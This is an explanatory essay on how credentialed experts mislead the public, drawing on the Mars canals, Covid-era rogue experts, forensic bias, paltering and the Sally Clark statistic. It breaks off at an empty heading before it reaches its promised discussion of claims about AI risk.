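# How credentialed experts make persuasive but misleading public claims, and how to judge expert claims about AI risk

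## What makes an expert's claim misleading, and why can listeners not simply check it?

Qualified people sometimes make public claims that lead listeners to believe more than the evidence supports. How this happens, and what listeners can do about it, is a topic in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people get knowledge from one another. A recent case is Robert Malone, a physician who took part in landmark studies behind mRNA vaccines. During the Covid-19 pandemic he became a prominent critic of those vaccines and reached a worldwide audience through the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience*. The philosophers Croce and Marsili (2025), in *Misplaced trust in expertise*, write that he repeatedly misreported data on side-effects to argue that the vaccines were dangerous and ineffective. Listeners could have looked up his medical degree and his part in the research, but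 very few could have checked the side-effect data.

In *Experts*, the paper that shaped the philosophical debate, Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a domain than most people do, and the skill to apply them to new questions. A reputational expert is someone whom people widely believe to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. Goldman admits that his definition excludes a person who knows all the evidence in a field but still gets its main questions largely wrong, so he allows a weaker sense of "expert" for people who know the evidence in a field and the current opinions in it. The weaker sense matters here because a speaker can know the evidence very well and still misreport it.

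A credential is a degree, accreditation or post. Goldman treats it as a certificate from other experts that the holder has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. A credentialed expert is a speaker with recognised qualifications, posts or prizes, whether or not these are relevant to the question at hand. A novice is a listener who cannot assess the technical evidence directly. Even a very well-educated person can be a novice, as a law professor is about vaccine trials.

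Novices fall back on markers of expertise, which are indirect signs of competence or honesty that they can check, such as a degree, a reputation or a record of predictions. When researchers asked 208 people which signs mattered most to them, relevant degrees, research experience, peer recognition and moral character ranked highest, according to the School of Social Ecology at the University of California, Irvine. Calibration is the match between how confident a speaker is and how often such claims prove right, or how strong the evidence for them is. A forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about ninety of them.

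### False, dishonest, mistaken, misleading

People often confuse four complaints about experts. A claim is false if it does not match the world, whatever the speaker believed and however good the evidence looked. It is a lie if the speaker believes it is untrue and asserts it in order to deceive. It is an honest mistake if it is false but the speaker made it in good faith and on good grounds. It is misleading if it would lead a reasonable listener to believe something the evidence does not support.

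A car repair shows the difference between a mistake, a lie and a misleading claim. A mechanic who inspects an engine properly and blames the carburettor, when the fault is in the injection pump, has made an honest mistake. A mechanic who knows the carburettor is fine but blames it to sell a new one is lying. A mechanic who barely glances under the bonnet and announces with complete confidence that the carburettor has gone is misleading the customer, even if it turns out to be broken. The customer wrongly believes that a competent person has found the fault.

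Croce and Marsili turn this into a two-part test. First, a reliable source on a question has adequate reasons for what they assert, by the standards of evidence in their field. Second, they qualify their claims to fit the strength of those reasons, hedging what is uncertain and stating plainly only what is well established.

### Two astronomers and the canals of Mars

The same paper illustrates the test with two men who were both wrong about Mars. In 1877 Giovanni Schiaparelli, of the Brera observatory in Milan, reported straight dark lines across the planet. He called them *canali*, which in Italian can mean natural channels or artificial canals. The lines do not exist. Telescopes of the time blurred together craters and other features that happened to lie in a row. But Schiaparelli's reading was reasonable by the observational standards of his day, and his contemporaries judged it so. People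 who believed him were right to trust him, even though the belief they formed was false.

In a popular article of 1893, *Il pianeta Marte*, Schiaparelli wrote that there was no need to attribute the lines on Mars to intelligent beings. He was inclined for the time being to think that the planet's own evolution had produced them, as the Earth's had produced the English Channel. Some of the lines seemed at times to double into parallel pairs, as exact as railway tracks. He declined to argue against the idea that intelligent beings had built these, since it involved nothing impossible, but he considered it unnecessary because nature also produces regular shapes, such as Saturn's ring and crystals. He also told readers that some people still dismissed the double lines as an illusion, or even a fraud.

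Percival Lowell, a wealthy Bostonian who had written books about East Asia, set up an observatory at Flagstaff, Arizona, in 1894 to look for intelligent life on Mars. He concluded that the lines visible on the planet were strips of vegetation along canals, which Martians had dug to carry water as the planet dried. According to American Heritage, his main argument was that lines so regular and straight were unlike anything nature would produce.

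The historians Putnam and Sheehan (2021), in *A complicated relationship*, report that Lowell told the Boston Scientific Society in May 1894 that intelligent builders were probably the true explanation for the canals. He had not yet looked through a telescope at Flagstaff. On 19 June he wrote in his observing log, "With the best will in the world, I can certainly see no canals." By the end of July, after about a month of observing, he had his full theory. He still hedged often in his log for the rest of that year, writing that he "suspected" or "glimpsed" canals and that one line a colleague had drawn was probably an illusion. The map he published in 1895 leaves out this uncertainty and shows 184 named canals as fixed and definite. Lowell presented the theory to the public in four lectures in a thousand-seat hall in Boston, then in magazine articles and a book.

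James Keeler, an astrophysicist at the Lick Observatory in California, complained to a colleague that Lowell "draws no line between what he sees and what he infers". That is a fair description of what went wrong. Schiaparelli and several other competent observers made the same mistake about the lines. But Lowell added the irrigation system himself, and he presented it to lay audiences with more confidence than a few months of flickering glimpses could justify.

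There is no sign that he was lying. He defended the theory for the rest of his life, and in 1916, the year he died, he was still writing that "not a single thing has been detected which it does not explain". A listener who looks only for signs of dishonesty will miss misleading claims that are made sincerely.

The contrast between the two men is less sharp than the philosophers make it. Lowell had almost no experience as a planetary observer in 1894, so he may not have been an expert when he formed his theory. Schiaparelli, for his part, was not always cautious. In the same 1893 article, he took the seasonal changes of the lines as proof that they carried water, and concluded that they were canals in fact and not only in name. The Vatican Observatory recounts that he later speculated about Martian engineers working under a minister of agriculture. In 1907 he told Lowell that the vegetation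 hypothesis was the most probable "for the moment". Schiaparelli's claims about the canals' builders matched his evidence, but his claims about water went beyond it, so it seems better to apply the test to single claims than to whole careers.

### Why truth is not the test

An expert's claim can be true by luck and still mislead, so it shouldn't be judged only by whether it is true. Croce and Marsili imagine a competent expert who announces that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, treats Covid-19 better than the antiviral remdesivir. The expert cites papers without mentioning that journals have retracted them, leaves out substantial contrary evidence, and speculates that drug companies are hiding the truth. Even if the conclusion happened to be right, the audience would have acquired the false belief that the evidence for it is strong. If the expert had instead said that the evidence was mixed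 at best and the idea worth exploring, the claim would have been unobjectionable.

Under this test, an honest dissenter does not mislead. Copernicus and Einstein broke with the consensus of their time without misrepresenting the evidence available to their colleagues, and this would be true even if their theories had been wrong. Defenders of the consensus can also mislead, by presenting a true and widely accepted finding as much more certain than it is. Croce and Marsili describe speakers who mislead this way as doing so "knowingly", but the test doesn't require that, and Lowell fits the rest of their description even though he did not mislead knowingly.

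The test's weakness is that it relies on the field's own standards of evidence. Goldman points out that a research community may habitually exaggerate the strength of its findings, especially to outsiders, because its funding depends on them. If a whole field's standards are loose, a speaker could meet them and still leave the public too confident in the field's claims.

### The novice and the two experts

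The test defines a misleading claim, but a listener cannot use it to spot one without knowing how good the reasons for the claim are. Socrates raises this difficulty in Plato's dialogue *Charmides* when he asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who is only pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson does not have the expert's reasons.

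Goldman gave the problem its modern form, in which a novice has to decide which of two apparent experts to believe when they contradict each other. Another expert could compare both claims with their own views of the subject, but a novice either has no such views or does not trust them enough to use them.

Goldman compares the novice with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. It is less clear how a novice could test someone who claims to understand vaccine trials.

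Goldman explains why listening to an expert's arguments helps a novice less than one might hope. He divides the statements in an argument into two sorts. Esoteric statements belong to the expert's specialism, and the novice cannot tell whether they are true. Sometimes the vocabulary is the obstacle, but often the novice understands the statement and has no way to check it. Exoteric statements lie outside the specialism, and anyone may be able to check them.

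A member of Lowell's audience in 1895 could check that he owned an observatory in Arizona. Anyone who had heard his earlier talk also knew that he had spoken publicly of intelligent builders before he began observing there. These facts were exoteric, meaning that a layperson could check them. The claims that fine straight lines crossed Mars and that they could not be natural were esoteric, meaning that a layperson could not check them. Lowell's argument depended on the esoteric claims, as experts' arguments usually do.

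Even a novice who took every premise on trust would need to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion. That takes specialist knowledge, and the rival expert will usually dispute the answer. The novice would also need to know which objections exist. Edward Barnard, using the 36-inch telescope at Lick, could find no straight narrow lines on Mars. A Bostonian who had never heard of this could not have noticed that Lowell's case did not address it.

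A claim can stop being esoteric over time. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only a specialist could assess it in 2000, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it that day by looking up. Similarly, anyone can now check Lowell's claims about canals on Mars by looking at photographs from spacecraft. But the photographs came far too late for Lowell's audience, and people who have to decide about a vaccine can't wait until they can check the expert's claims themselves.

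Novices who cannot judge a claim might judge the person making it, but picking out the competent people in a field seems to require competence in that field. Anyone who had that would hardly need the expert. Credentials do not solve this problem by themselves, because if a degree is a certificate from other experts, the novice has to know that those experts are competent. Counting how many experts agree does not solve it either. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that agreement among experts is good evidence only if they are suitably independent of one another, and that judging how much they should rely on each other takes inside knowledge of the field. Goldman thinks that indirect evidence, above all track records, gives novices a partial way out, while Levy is much more pessimistic.

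### Trust and misplaced trust

Refusing to defer to experts at all is a bad policy. Levy lists some ordinary questions about whether to get a booster vaccine, cut out sugar, or buy a house on the beach in spite of forecasts of rising seas. Very few people have the data and the competence to answer even one of these alone. Herzog (2025), in *Have people really had enough of experts?*, observes that we are all laypeople in the overwhelming majority of areas. Even a biologist without special training in evolutionary theory accepts it partly on trust, and scientists who write a paper together typically cannot replicate each other's share of the work.

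Deferring to experts also tends to work. People who need a car repaired or a bad cold treated usually do better by asking someone who knows. A doctor who is wrong one time in ten is a better guide than a patient who is wrong half the time, even though a patient who defers will sometimes accept a mistake.

The problem to explain is therefore misplaced trust, which Croce and Marsili define as believing someone because you assume they are an expert, and so reliable on the question, when they are not reliable on it. That person may lack the competence or may misuse it. Croce and Marsili contrast this with the popular explanation that misconceptions spread because the public has turned against experts. The surveys they cite are mixed. Some show growing distrust, notably over climate change and vaccines, but the share of American adults with good or high confidence that scientists act in the public's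 interest was 76% in early 2016 and 77% in 2021.

Their evidence that misplaced trust causes much of the harm is weaker. They offer only an impression from their own experience, that people who repeat debunked claims about vaccines often justify them by naming a scientist. Still, it describes a familiar sort of person, who agrees that experts should decide whether a vaccine is safe, looks for one, and ends up trusting Robert Malone. Advice to trust the experts doesn't help this person, who believes they are already following it.

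## Which kinds of expert mislead, and do they know it?

In *Misplaced trust in expertise*, Croce and Marsili sort people who are wrongly trusted as experts into fake experts, rogue experts and epistemic trespassers.

A fake expert speaks with authority about a field without being competent in it. One example is Del Bigtree, a television and film producer with no medical training. He made the 2016 film *Vaxxed*, which promoted the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. He also heads an anti-vaccination group and draws large crowds.

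A rogue expert is competent in a field but repeatedly makes public claims about some question in that field without adequate reasons. Croce and Marsili put Luc Montagnier in this group, along with Malone. Montagnier shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine and became notorious for what they call "wild claims" about DNA teleportation, the memory of water and Covid-19 vaccines. A normally reliable expert who occasionally lies or slips up is not a rogue expert.

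An epistemic trespasser relies on their competence in one field to pass judgement in another where they lack it. Shiva Ayyadurai, for example, is an MIT-trained engineer with a PhD in biological engineering but no expertise in virology or infectious disease. During the pandemic he claimed that treatments such as vitamin C and hydroxychloroquine could cure Covid-19.

The types overlap, and Croce and Marsili don't try to draw sharp lines between them. Montagnier's views on water, for example, arguably took him outside his field as well. For a listener, the types differ mainly in which check would catch the speaker. Looking up Bigtree's qualifications is enough to catch him. To catch Ayyadurai, the listener must also compare his qualifications with the topic, and neither check catches Malone.

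### Are rogue experts the most dangerous?

Croce and Marsili argue that rogue experts show most or all of the usual markers of expertise. Their degrees and achievements are real, and they used to be reliable. There may be warning signs, such as an accusation of misconduct or a history of debunked claims, but a listener can explain these away, for example by supposing that colleagues who denounced a scientist were uniting against a dissenter.

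This is a good argument that a reasonable person can fall for a rogue expert, but a weaker one that rogue experts do the most harm, since harm also depends on how many people listen and what they do as a result. The philosophers give no figures comparing audiences, and their account of Bigtree shows that a man without credentials can fill a rally. They also concede that rogue experts gradually lose their reputations, so that trusting them becomes less reasonable over time. And a trespasser into a neighbouring field may be just as hard to detect, since few people know where biological engineering stops and virology begins. It seems safer to conclude that rogue experts are especially hard to detect for listeners who check credentials.

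### The case against trespassing

Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies, concluded that the treatment did not work, and dismissed him as a crackpot. He accused them of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses him as the first example and adds that vitamin C tablet makers financed Pauling's promotion of the vitamin.

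Pauling crossed an obvious line. Ballantyne thinks that trespassing is also common where the line is harder to see, on what he calls hybridised questions. These are questions that take evidence or skills from two or more fields. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all hold part of the evidence about what killed the dinosaurs. His argument goes like this:

1. To answer a question reliably, a person needs enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it.
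2. When a question is hybridised, some of that evidence or skill belongs to another field.
3. Experts who answer it from within a single field often lack what the other field has.
4. Experts who realise this have learned that they formed their opinion in an unreliable way.
5. They should therefore become less confident, unless they have good reason to think that the gap does no harm.
6. They rarely have such a reason.

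Ballantyne concludes that these experts should usually either learn the other field or stop giving confident answers. He doesn't object to their investigating the question, and he thinks a trespasser can get it right, but only by luck.

He considers three reasons a trespasser might give for staying confident. One is that the other field has nothing to contribute. Most people rightly think this about astrology, but outsiders find it hard to recognise a worthless field, and researchers are often too dismissive of work they don't do themselves. Another is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter, but then they need to explain why informed people are still arguing about it.

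Ballantyne expects trespassers to argue most often that their skills carry over. He cites the biologist Richard Dawkins, who doubts that philosophers of religion have any relevant expertise that scientists lack. Psychologists have studied how well skills carry over, and the results are mixed. In a 1991 study by Samuel Wineburg, historians and high-school students tried to explain the Battle of Lexington, the first fight of the American Revolution, from fragmentary and conflicting documents. Historians trained in American history did best, followed by other historians and then the students. In another study, Brazilian children could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street, but couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school. Ballantyne infers that skills become less reliable the further people take them from where they learned them. Someone with no track record in a new field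 can't tell whether their skills still work there.

### When crossing a boundary is reasonable

Critics reply that experts routinely cross boundaries without doing anything suspicious. The haematologist in charge of a patient may reject an oncologist's recommendation of a bone marrow transplant because the patient can't absorb enough nutrition to survive it. An estate agent who has seen hundreds of house sales may spot an error in a lender's mortgage documents. Fields overlap and competence comes in degrees, so on this view an expert's authority depends on how far their training covers the particular question. A hospital's lawyer can speak with authority about how policy defines brain death, but not about ventilator settings.

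Ballantyne could accept much of this. He suspects that answering most important questions requires trespassing into other fields, and he advises people who do so to work with colleagues from those fields who can check their answers. The remaining disagreement is about whether to start from suspicion.

In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who gets to decide where a field's boundaries are. In practice, the members of a field recognise one another as experts and give outsiders no say. Smith grants that this often works well, but he thinks a group can occupy a field without having the knowledge it claims, which he calls squatting. His examples include the "freshwater" school of macroeconomics, whose members won Nobel prizes for models that, in his view, bore little resemblance to reality. Other economists had criticised those models for years,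 but he thinks the critics succeeded only when they took their case to the public.

Smith also lists outsiders who did well. The mathematician John von Neumann contributed to economics, a brewer named Gosset contributed to statistics, and the physicist Richard Feynman helped explain the Challenger disaster. Early in the pandemic Zeynep Tufekci, writing as a journalist, argued against official guidance that played down masks, and the health authorities later agreed with her. In an experiment Smith cites, roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to overcome people's reluctance to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group had more novel ideas for the other groups' problem than for its own.

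These examples show that outsiders can be right, but Smith chose them because they were right, and he acknowledges that many cranks did harm during the same pandemic. The safety-gear experiment measured novelty, and Pauling's ideas about vitamin C were novel too. Von Neumann and Gosset also produced technical work that economists and statisticians could examine, rather than just announcing conclusions to the public. So a listener has reason to ask what a speaker from outside a field has done to learn it, but not to dismiss them. Some cases are harder because no single field covers the question, such as the statistician Ronald Fisher on smoking, or almost anyone on the risks of AI.

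### Experts who don't notice their own bias

An expert who slants the evidence for a paying client may not know it. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from case files. The researchers told some, chosen at random, that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. There was no real case, and everyone scored the same offenders. In real trials, experts may favour one side simply because lawyers chose experts who already agreed with them. Random assignment rules out that explanation.

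The pressure on the experts was mild. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent one side, and only four of the 108 guessed that the job was not real. They used two standard risk instruments, one of which was a checklist of psychopathic traits where 30 is the usual threshold for danger. The prosecution's experts scored the same offenders about three points higher on that checklist, on average, than the defence's experts did. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if they were meeting in court, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Boccaccini says ordinary variation would produce such a gap less than 3% of the time.

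The differences were smaller on the other instrument, which leaves less to the evaluator's judgement. The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert rated the offender as riskier than about 80% of the defence experts did. Murrie stresses in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert was biased and that most people in his profession try to be objective.

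They also seem to have had little idea that they were failing. After the study, the researchers sent participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this kind of bias. Public-sector experts named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named the experienced. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call this a blind spot, since the experts knew about the bias in general but often didn't see that it could affect them.

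Part of the slant in real trials probably begins before any expert is hired. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Most would work for either side or the court in a capital case. But 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Those 18 tended to oppose the death penalty most strongly.

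A more recent experiment had a weaker result. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge the credibility of an allegation of child sexual abuse. Ratings did not differ significantly between participants supposedly hired by the defence, the victim's side and the court. But those on the defence's side emphasised evidence against the child's statement more than those on the victim's side did. More than half of the participants were students, and the reward was at most a seven-euro voucher, so they may have felt less loyalty than a working expert would. An expert who gives the same rating as a neutral colleague could still leave a court with a one-sided picture of the evidence.

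Experts can also be wrong about how much they know. Ballantyne expects trespassers, experts who make judgments outside their field, to be oblivious, because people who know little about a subject often lack the knowledge needed to notice their mistakes. Psychologists call this the Dunning–Kruger effect.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) found in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* that people who rated their financial knowledge highly were more likely to claim familiarity with financial concepts that do not exist, regardless of how much they actually knew. *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, also from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that 100 participants rated their knowledge of 15 terms, including three the researchers had invented, such as "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". In another experiment with 49 people, self-proclaimed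 experts were still more likely to claim they knew terms like "meta-toxins", even after the researchers warned that some items were fake.

The researchers also changed how expert people felt by randomly giving them an easy quiz on American geography, a hard one, or none. The easy quiz made people think they knew more about geography, and they then claimed more knowledge of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

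These participants were experts only in their own opinion, so the study does not show that professors or prizewinners overclaim. Winning a prize might well produce the same feeling of expertise as an easy quiz, but the study did not test that. People also overclaimed specifically about the subject they felt they knew, such as biology. This suggests that experts risk overclaiming in their own field, and in other fields they feel they know.

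### What professional training protects against

Other evidence is more favourable to experts. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested whether political sympathies affect how people interpret the law. They gave legal problems designed to provoke political bias to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public.

One problem asked whether an officer had broken a statute by passing information to a family-counselling centre. The researchers varied whether the centre supported or opposed abortion rights, which should not have affected the legal answer. Kahan and colleagues report that, among members of the public, 52% of egalitarian individualists and 53% of hierarchical communitarians, a group with opposing values, found a violation when the centre supported abortion rights. When the centre opposed them, the two groups'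 answers differed more, and 60% of the egalitarian individualists found a violation.

Judges with different values largely agreed on the answers, and so did the lawyers. The law students were only modestly less biased than the public, which suggests that experience as well as study helps protect against this bias.

The same judges split along cultural lines over climate change and marijuana legalisation, much as the public did. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional judgement protects experts from political bias only on questions within their profession. This supports Ballantyne's worry about trespassing. It also suggests that educated audiences usually lack this protection when they listen to an expert, because the subject is nearly always outside their own field.

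The forensic experts, however, slanted their scores while working within their own field. The most likely explanation is that the two experiments tested different pressures. The judges only had to set aside their politics, which their profession trains them to do, whereas the forensic experts believed they were working for one side. A listener therefore has more reason to worry about who is paying an expert, or whether the expert has left their field, than about the private politics of an expert speaking within it.

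### Misleading people for their own good

Experts sometimes knowingly shade the truth because they think it will help the public. Anthony Fauci, who led the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, has described doing something like this in 2020, when he repeatedly told Americans how many people would need to be immune to Covid-19 for the epidemic to die down.

The threshold for herd immunity depends on how contagious the disease is. If each infected person would infect R others in a population with no immunity, the simplest model predicts that the epidemic shrinks once the immune share exceeds 1 − 1/R. That is 67% if R is 3, and 80% if R is 5. Nobody knew the exact value of R for Covid-19, so an honest estimate of the threshold had to be a range.

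Early in the pandemic Fauci usually put the herd immunity threshold at 60 to 70%, as most experts did. By late autumn he was saying 70 to 75%, and in December he went as high as 85%. That month he told Donald McNeil of The New York Times that he had raised the figure partly because of new science and partly because he sensed that the country was ready to hear what he really thought. He had said 70 to 75% when polls suggested that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. When newer polls put the share at 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit." He believed that the true figure was between 70 and 90%, and stressed that nobody really knew. A few days later he told CNN that his figures were estimates extrapolated from measles, and that going from 75 to 85% was not a big leap.

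The later figures all fell within the range that Fauci considered plausible, so it is hard to call any of them false. But a listener who heard the number rise would assume that scientists had learned something new about the virus, when part of the change reflected opinion polls about vaccines. To match his confidence to the evidence, he should have given the whole range from the start and said how uncertain it was.

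One episode like this does not make someone a rogue expert. But Croce and Marsili warn that when people discover that an expert has been unreliable, they may start to doubt experts in general. In trying to encourage vaccination, Fauci risked giving hesitant people a reason to distrust the next figure they heard.

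## How is a misleading argument built from real facts and figures?

None of Fauci's herd immunity figures was plainly false, but people who followed them got the wrong idea of why the numbers kept rising. In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) revive the old word "palter" for misleading people this way on purpose, by using true statements to create a false impression.

A palterer means to deceive, as a liar does, but says nothing false. Zeckhauser, who plays tournament bridge, uses himself as an example. If someone asked how well he played, he could truthfully say that he had recently reached the finals of the World Pairs Championship. He would leave out that one pair in ten reached those finals, and that he more often does worse.

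Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that palters do more harm in total than lies. A palterer who is caught can claim that the listener misunderstood, so the risk of punishment is low. There are also many more ways to palter about a fact than to lie about it. Schauer and Zeckhauser admit that a count would be difficult.

### What listeners add for themselves

Paltering works because listeners take in more than the literal meaning. In his 1975 paper "Logic and Conversation", the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the occasion needs. When a speaker's words seem to fall short of this, the listener works out what the speaker must have meant. Grice used the term "implicature" for a message that a speaker conveys without stating it.

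Wiegmann's *Is lying morally different from misleading?* gives the example of Dennis, who is going to a party after work and doesn't want Rebecca to come. When she asks whether he is going, he replies, "I have to work." Rebecca assumes that this answers her question and concludes that he won't be there. Dennis could have added "but I'm going afterwards" without contradicting himself, so he can later insist that he never said he was staying away.

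An expert can mislead people with a true statement, such as "There is no evidence that this drug damages the liver," when nobody has tested the drug. Listeners will assume that somebody looked for liver damage.

### Comparisons, dates and standards of proof

Leaving out a comparison misleads in a similar way. "This pill doubles your risk of a blood clot" sounds alarming if the listener isn't told that the risk rises from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. Few people can tell whether a number is large without something to compare it with, so they guess. Someone who hears that a pair reached a bridge final, for example, would guess that very few pairs do. Sponsors can also mislead by publicising only the favourable studies.

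A speaker can get almost any trend from figures that go up and down by choosing where to start. Suppose a town has 50 burglaries in one year, 90 in the next and 60 in the third. The mayor can truthfully say that burglary has fallen by a third since last year, and the mayor's opponent can just as truthfully say that it has risen by a fifth in two years. A listener who asks for the whole series will usually see the problem at once.

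It is harder to notice when someone demands proof from only one side. No body of evidence removes every doubt, so a critic can always ask for more. For example, a critic might dismiss a vaccine trial with 30,000 participants because it lasted only six months, then rely on a story about a neighbour who fell ill. Unequal standards are sometimes justified, but someone with a good reason for one can explain it. Regulators make drug companies prove that a new drug is safe, rather than making patients prove that it isn't, because approving a dangerous drug could kill people.

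A speaker can also switch between a bold version of a claim and a modest one. For example, someone might say that "diet cures cancer". If a critic objects, the speaker retreats to "I'm only saying that nutrition matters to patients", which nobody disputes, and returns to the bold claim once the critic has left. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this the "motte and bailey" in a 2005 paper, after a type of medieval castle. People preferred to live in the bailey, which was pleasant but hard to defend, and retreated under attack to the motte, a mound with a cramped but strong tower. A speaker who withdraws an exaggeration for good is making an honest correction. Two people on the same side can also be mistaken for a motte and bailey when one believes the bold claim and the other only the modest one.

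Finally, a speaker can calculate a precise figure from a false assumption. Anyone who checks the arithmetic may find no mistake. *JANUS* (2026), a paper on misleading communication by language models, cites earlier research showing that numerical precision also changes how people interpret a figure. Some formulas about AI rely on false assumptions in this way, but the best-known example comes from the English murder trial of Sally Clark.

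### How palterers and their targets see it

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 184 managers taking a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. Just over half (52%) said they paltered, or misled people with true statements, in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said they told outright lies that often. Almost a third thought they were being honest when they paltered, but only 5% thought so about their lies.

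In one of the experiments, 80 students each played a landowner and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The buyer planned to develop the land commercially, which made it much more valuable. When the student asked about this, some buyers admitted it and some lied. Others paltered, saying they had only ever developed residential property. Among students who heard the truth, 92% believed the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 8% of those who heard the palter and 3% of those who heard the lie. The average price they would accept was $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. So the palter worked about as well as the lie. When the students learned the buyer's real plans, they rated the palterers about as dishonest as the liars.

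In an online version of the experiment with 98 pairs of buyers and sellers, buyers told to palter (mislead with true statements) rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7 on average, while the sellers they had misled rated it at 2.8. A fifth of the buyers told to answer honestly paltered anyway.

One of the paper's co-authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Three of her co-authors state in Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49* that she helped collect data for the survey of managers but for none of the experiments. The page contains no allegation of fault in this paper, and Rogers has posted the survey data online. According to FORRT's *Artful paltering*, a 2023 replication again found no significant difference in how unethical people considered palterers and liars. That doesn't prove there is none, but Wiegmann's larger study, with 761 participants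 and ten matched pairs of cases, also found that people judged lying and misleading about morally equal. Most of them would still rather mislead than lie if they had to deceive someone.

This suggests that an expert who palters may feel honest while doing it. Negotiators who palter risk their reputation because the other side may find out what they were hiding, but a podcast audience may never find out what an expert hid.

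### Paltering and bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" a technical meaning in his essay *On Bullshit*. A bullshitter wants to make the right impression and doesn't care whether a statement is true, whereas a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Frankfurt thought this indifference made bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lies. Listeners seem to be more forgiving of bullshitters than of liars. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* describes an experiment in which 204 students rated how likely 42 statements were to be true. They gave higher ratings to statements attributed to a known bullshitter than to the same statements attributed to a known liar.

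When competent experts deliberately mislead people about their own subject, "paltering" usually describes it better than "bullshit". They know the evidence, and they need that knowledge to choose true statements that give a false impression. Frankfurt's idea of bullshit fits better when an expert answers a question outside their field to avoid seeming ignorant. He thought people can hardly avoid bullshit when they have to talk about things they don't understand. But many misleading experts do neither. Lowell, for example, cared very much whether there were canals on Mars, and believed that there were.

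### One in 73 million

Sally Clark was an English solicitor whose first son, Christopher, died suddenly in 1996 at 11 weeks old. Her second son, Harry, died about a year later at eight weeks. Prosecutors charged her with murdering both. At her trial in 1999, Sir Roy Meadow, a distinguished paediatrician, testified for the prosecution that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. Cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), is the sudden death of a baby that remains unexplained after a thorough investigation.

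Meadow started from a real figure. A respected study had found that SIDS killed one baby in 8,543 in affluent families where the parents did not smoke and the mother was over 26. He squared it:

1/8,543 × 1/8,543 = 1/72,982,849, or about 1 in 73 million

In testimony reproduced on the website Understanding Uncertainty, he compared this to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National, a British horse race, four years in a row and winning each time.

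The chance of two events both happening is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first has happened. Squaring a single figure is correct only if the events are independent, meaning the first makes the second neither more nor less likely. Independence is a fair assumption about different horses in different years, but not about two brothers, who share parents, many genes and usually a home. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) said in a public statement that unknown genetic or environmental factors might make a second death much more likely in a family that had already had one. The society called the calculation invalid and said the figure had "no statistical basis".

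Peter Fleming, one of the researchers behind the original study, told a later hearing that its figure of 1 in 73 million was never intended as a real estimate. He said the paragraphs before it made clear that it rested on assumptions "we knew were not correct", according to The Independent's *Child abuse expert 'used statistics out of context' at cot death trial*. Meadow had seen a draft of the study and written its preface.

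The philosopher Neven Sesardic gives the strongest defence of Meadow in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* (2007). He points out that Meadow had argued in print in 1997 that there was no reason to expect SIDS to recur within a family, and that many specialists agreed. The American Academy of Pediatrics thought in 2001 that later siblings were probably not at higher risk. Parents who have lost one baby may also watch the next more carefully, which would make a second death less likely. Other studies did find a higher risk for siblings, but Sesardic thinks it very unlikely to be more than four times the normal risk. Even at four times the normal risk, the chance of two SIDS deaths in a family like Clark's would be about 1 in 18 million. He thinks the statisticians were the ones who left their field, by making pronouncements about paediatrics.

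This is a good reply to the charge that Meadow made a beginner's mistake, and it suggests he was sincere, but it doesn't excuse how he presented the figure. Specialists disagreed about whether SIDS deaths were independent, and the jury needed to know that the figure depended on the answer. Sesardic replies that the defence never asked Meadow to justify the assumption of independence. But by Croce and Marsili's test, an expert should express that kind of doubt without being asked.

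### Why it was not the chance of innocence

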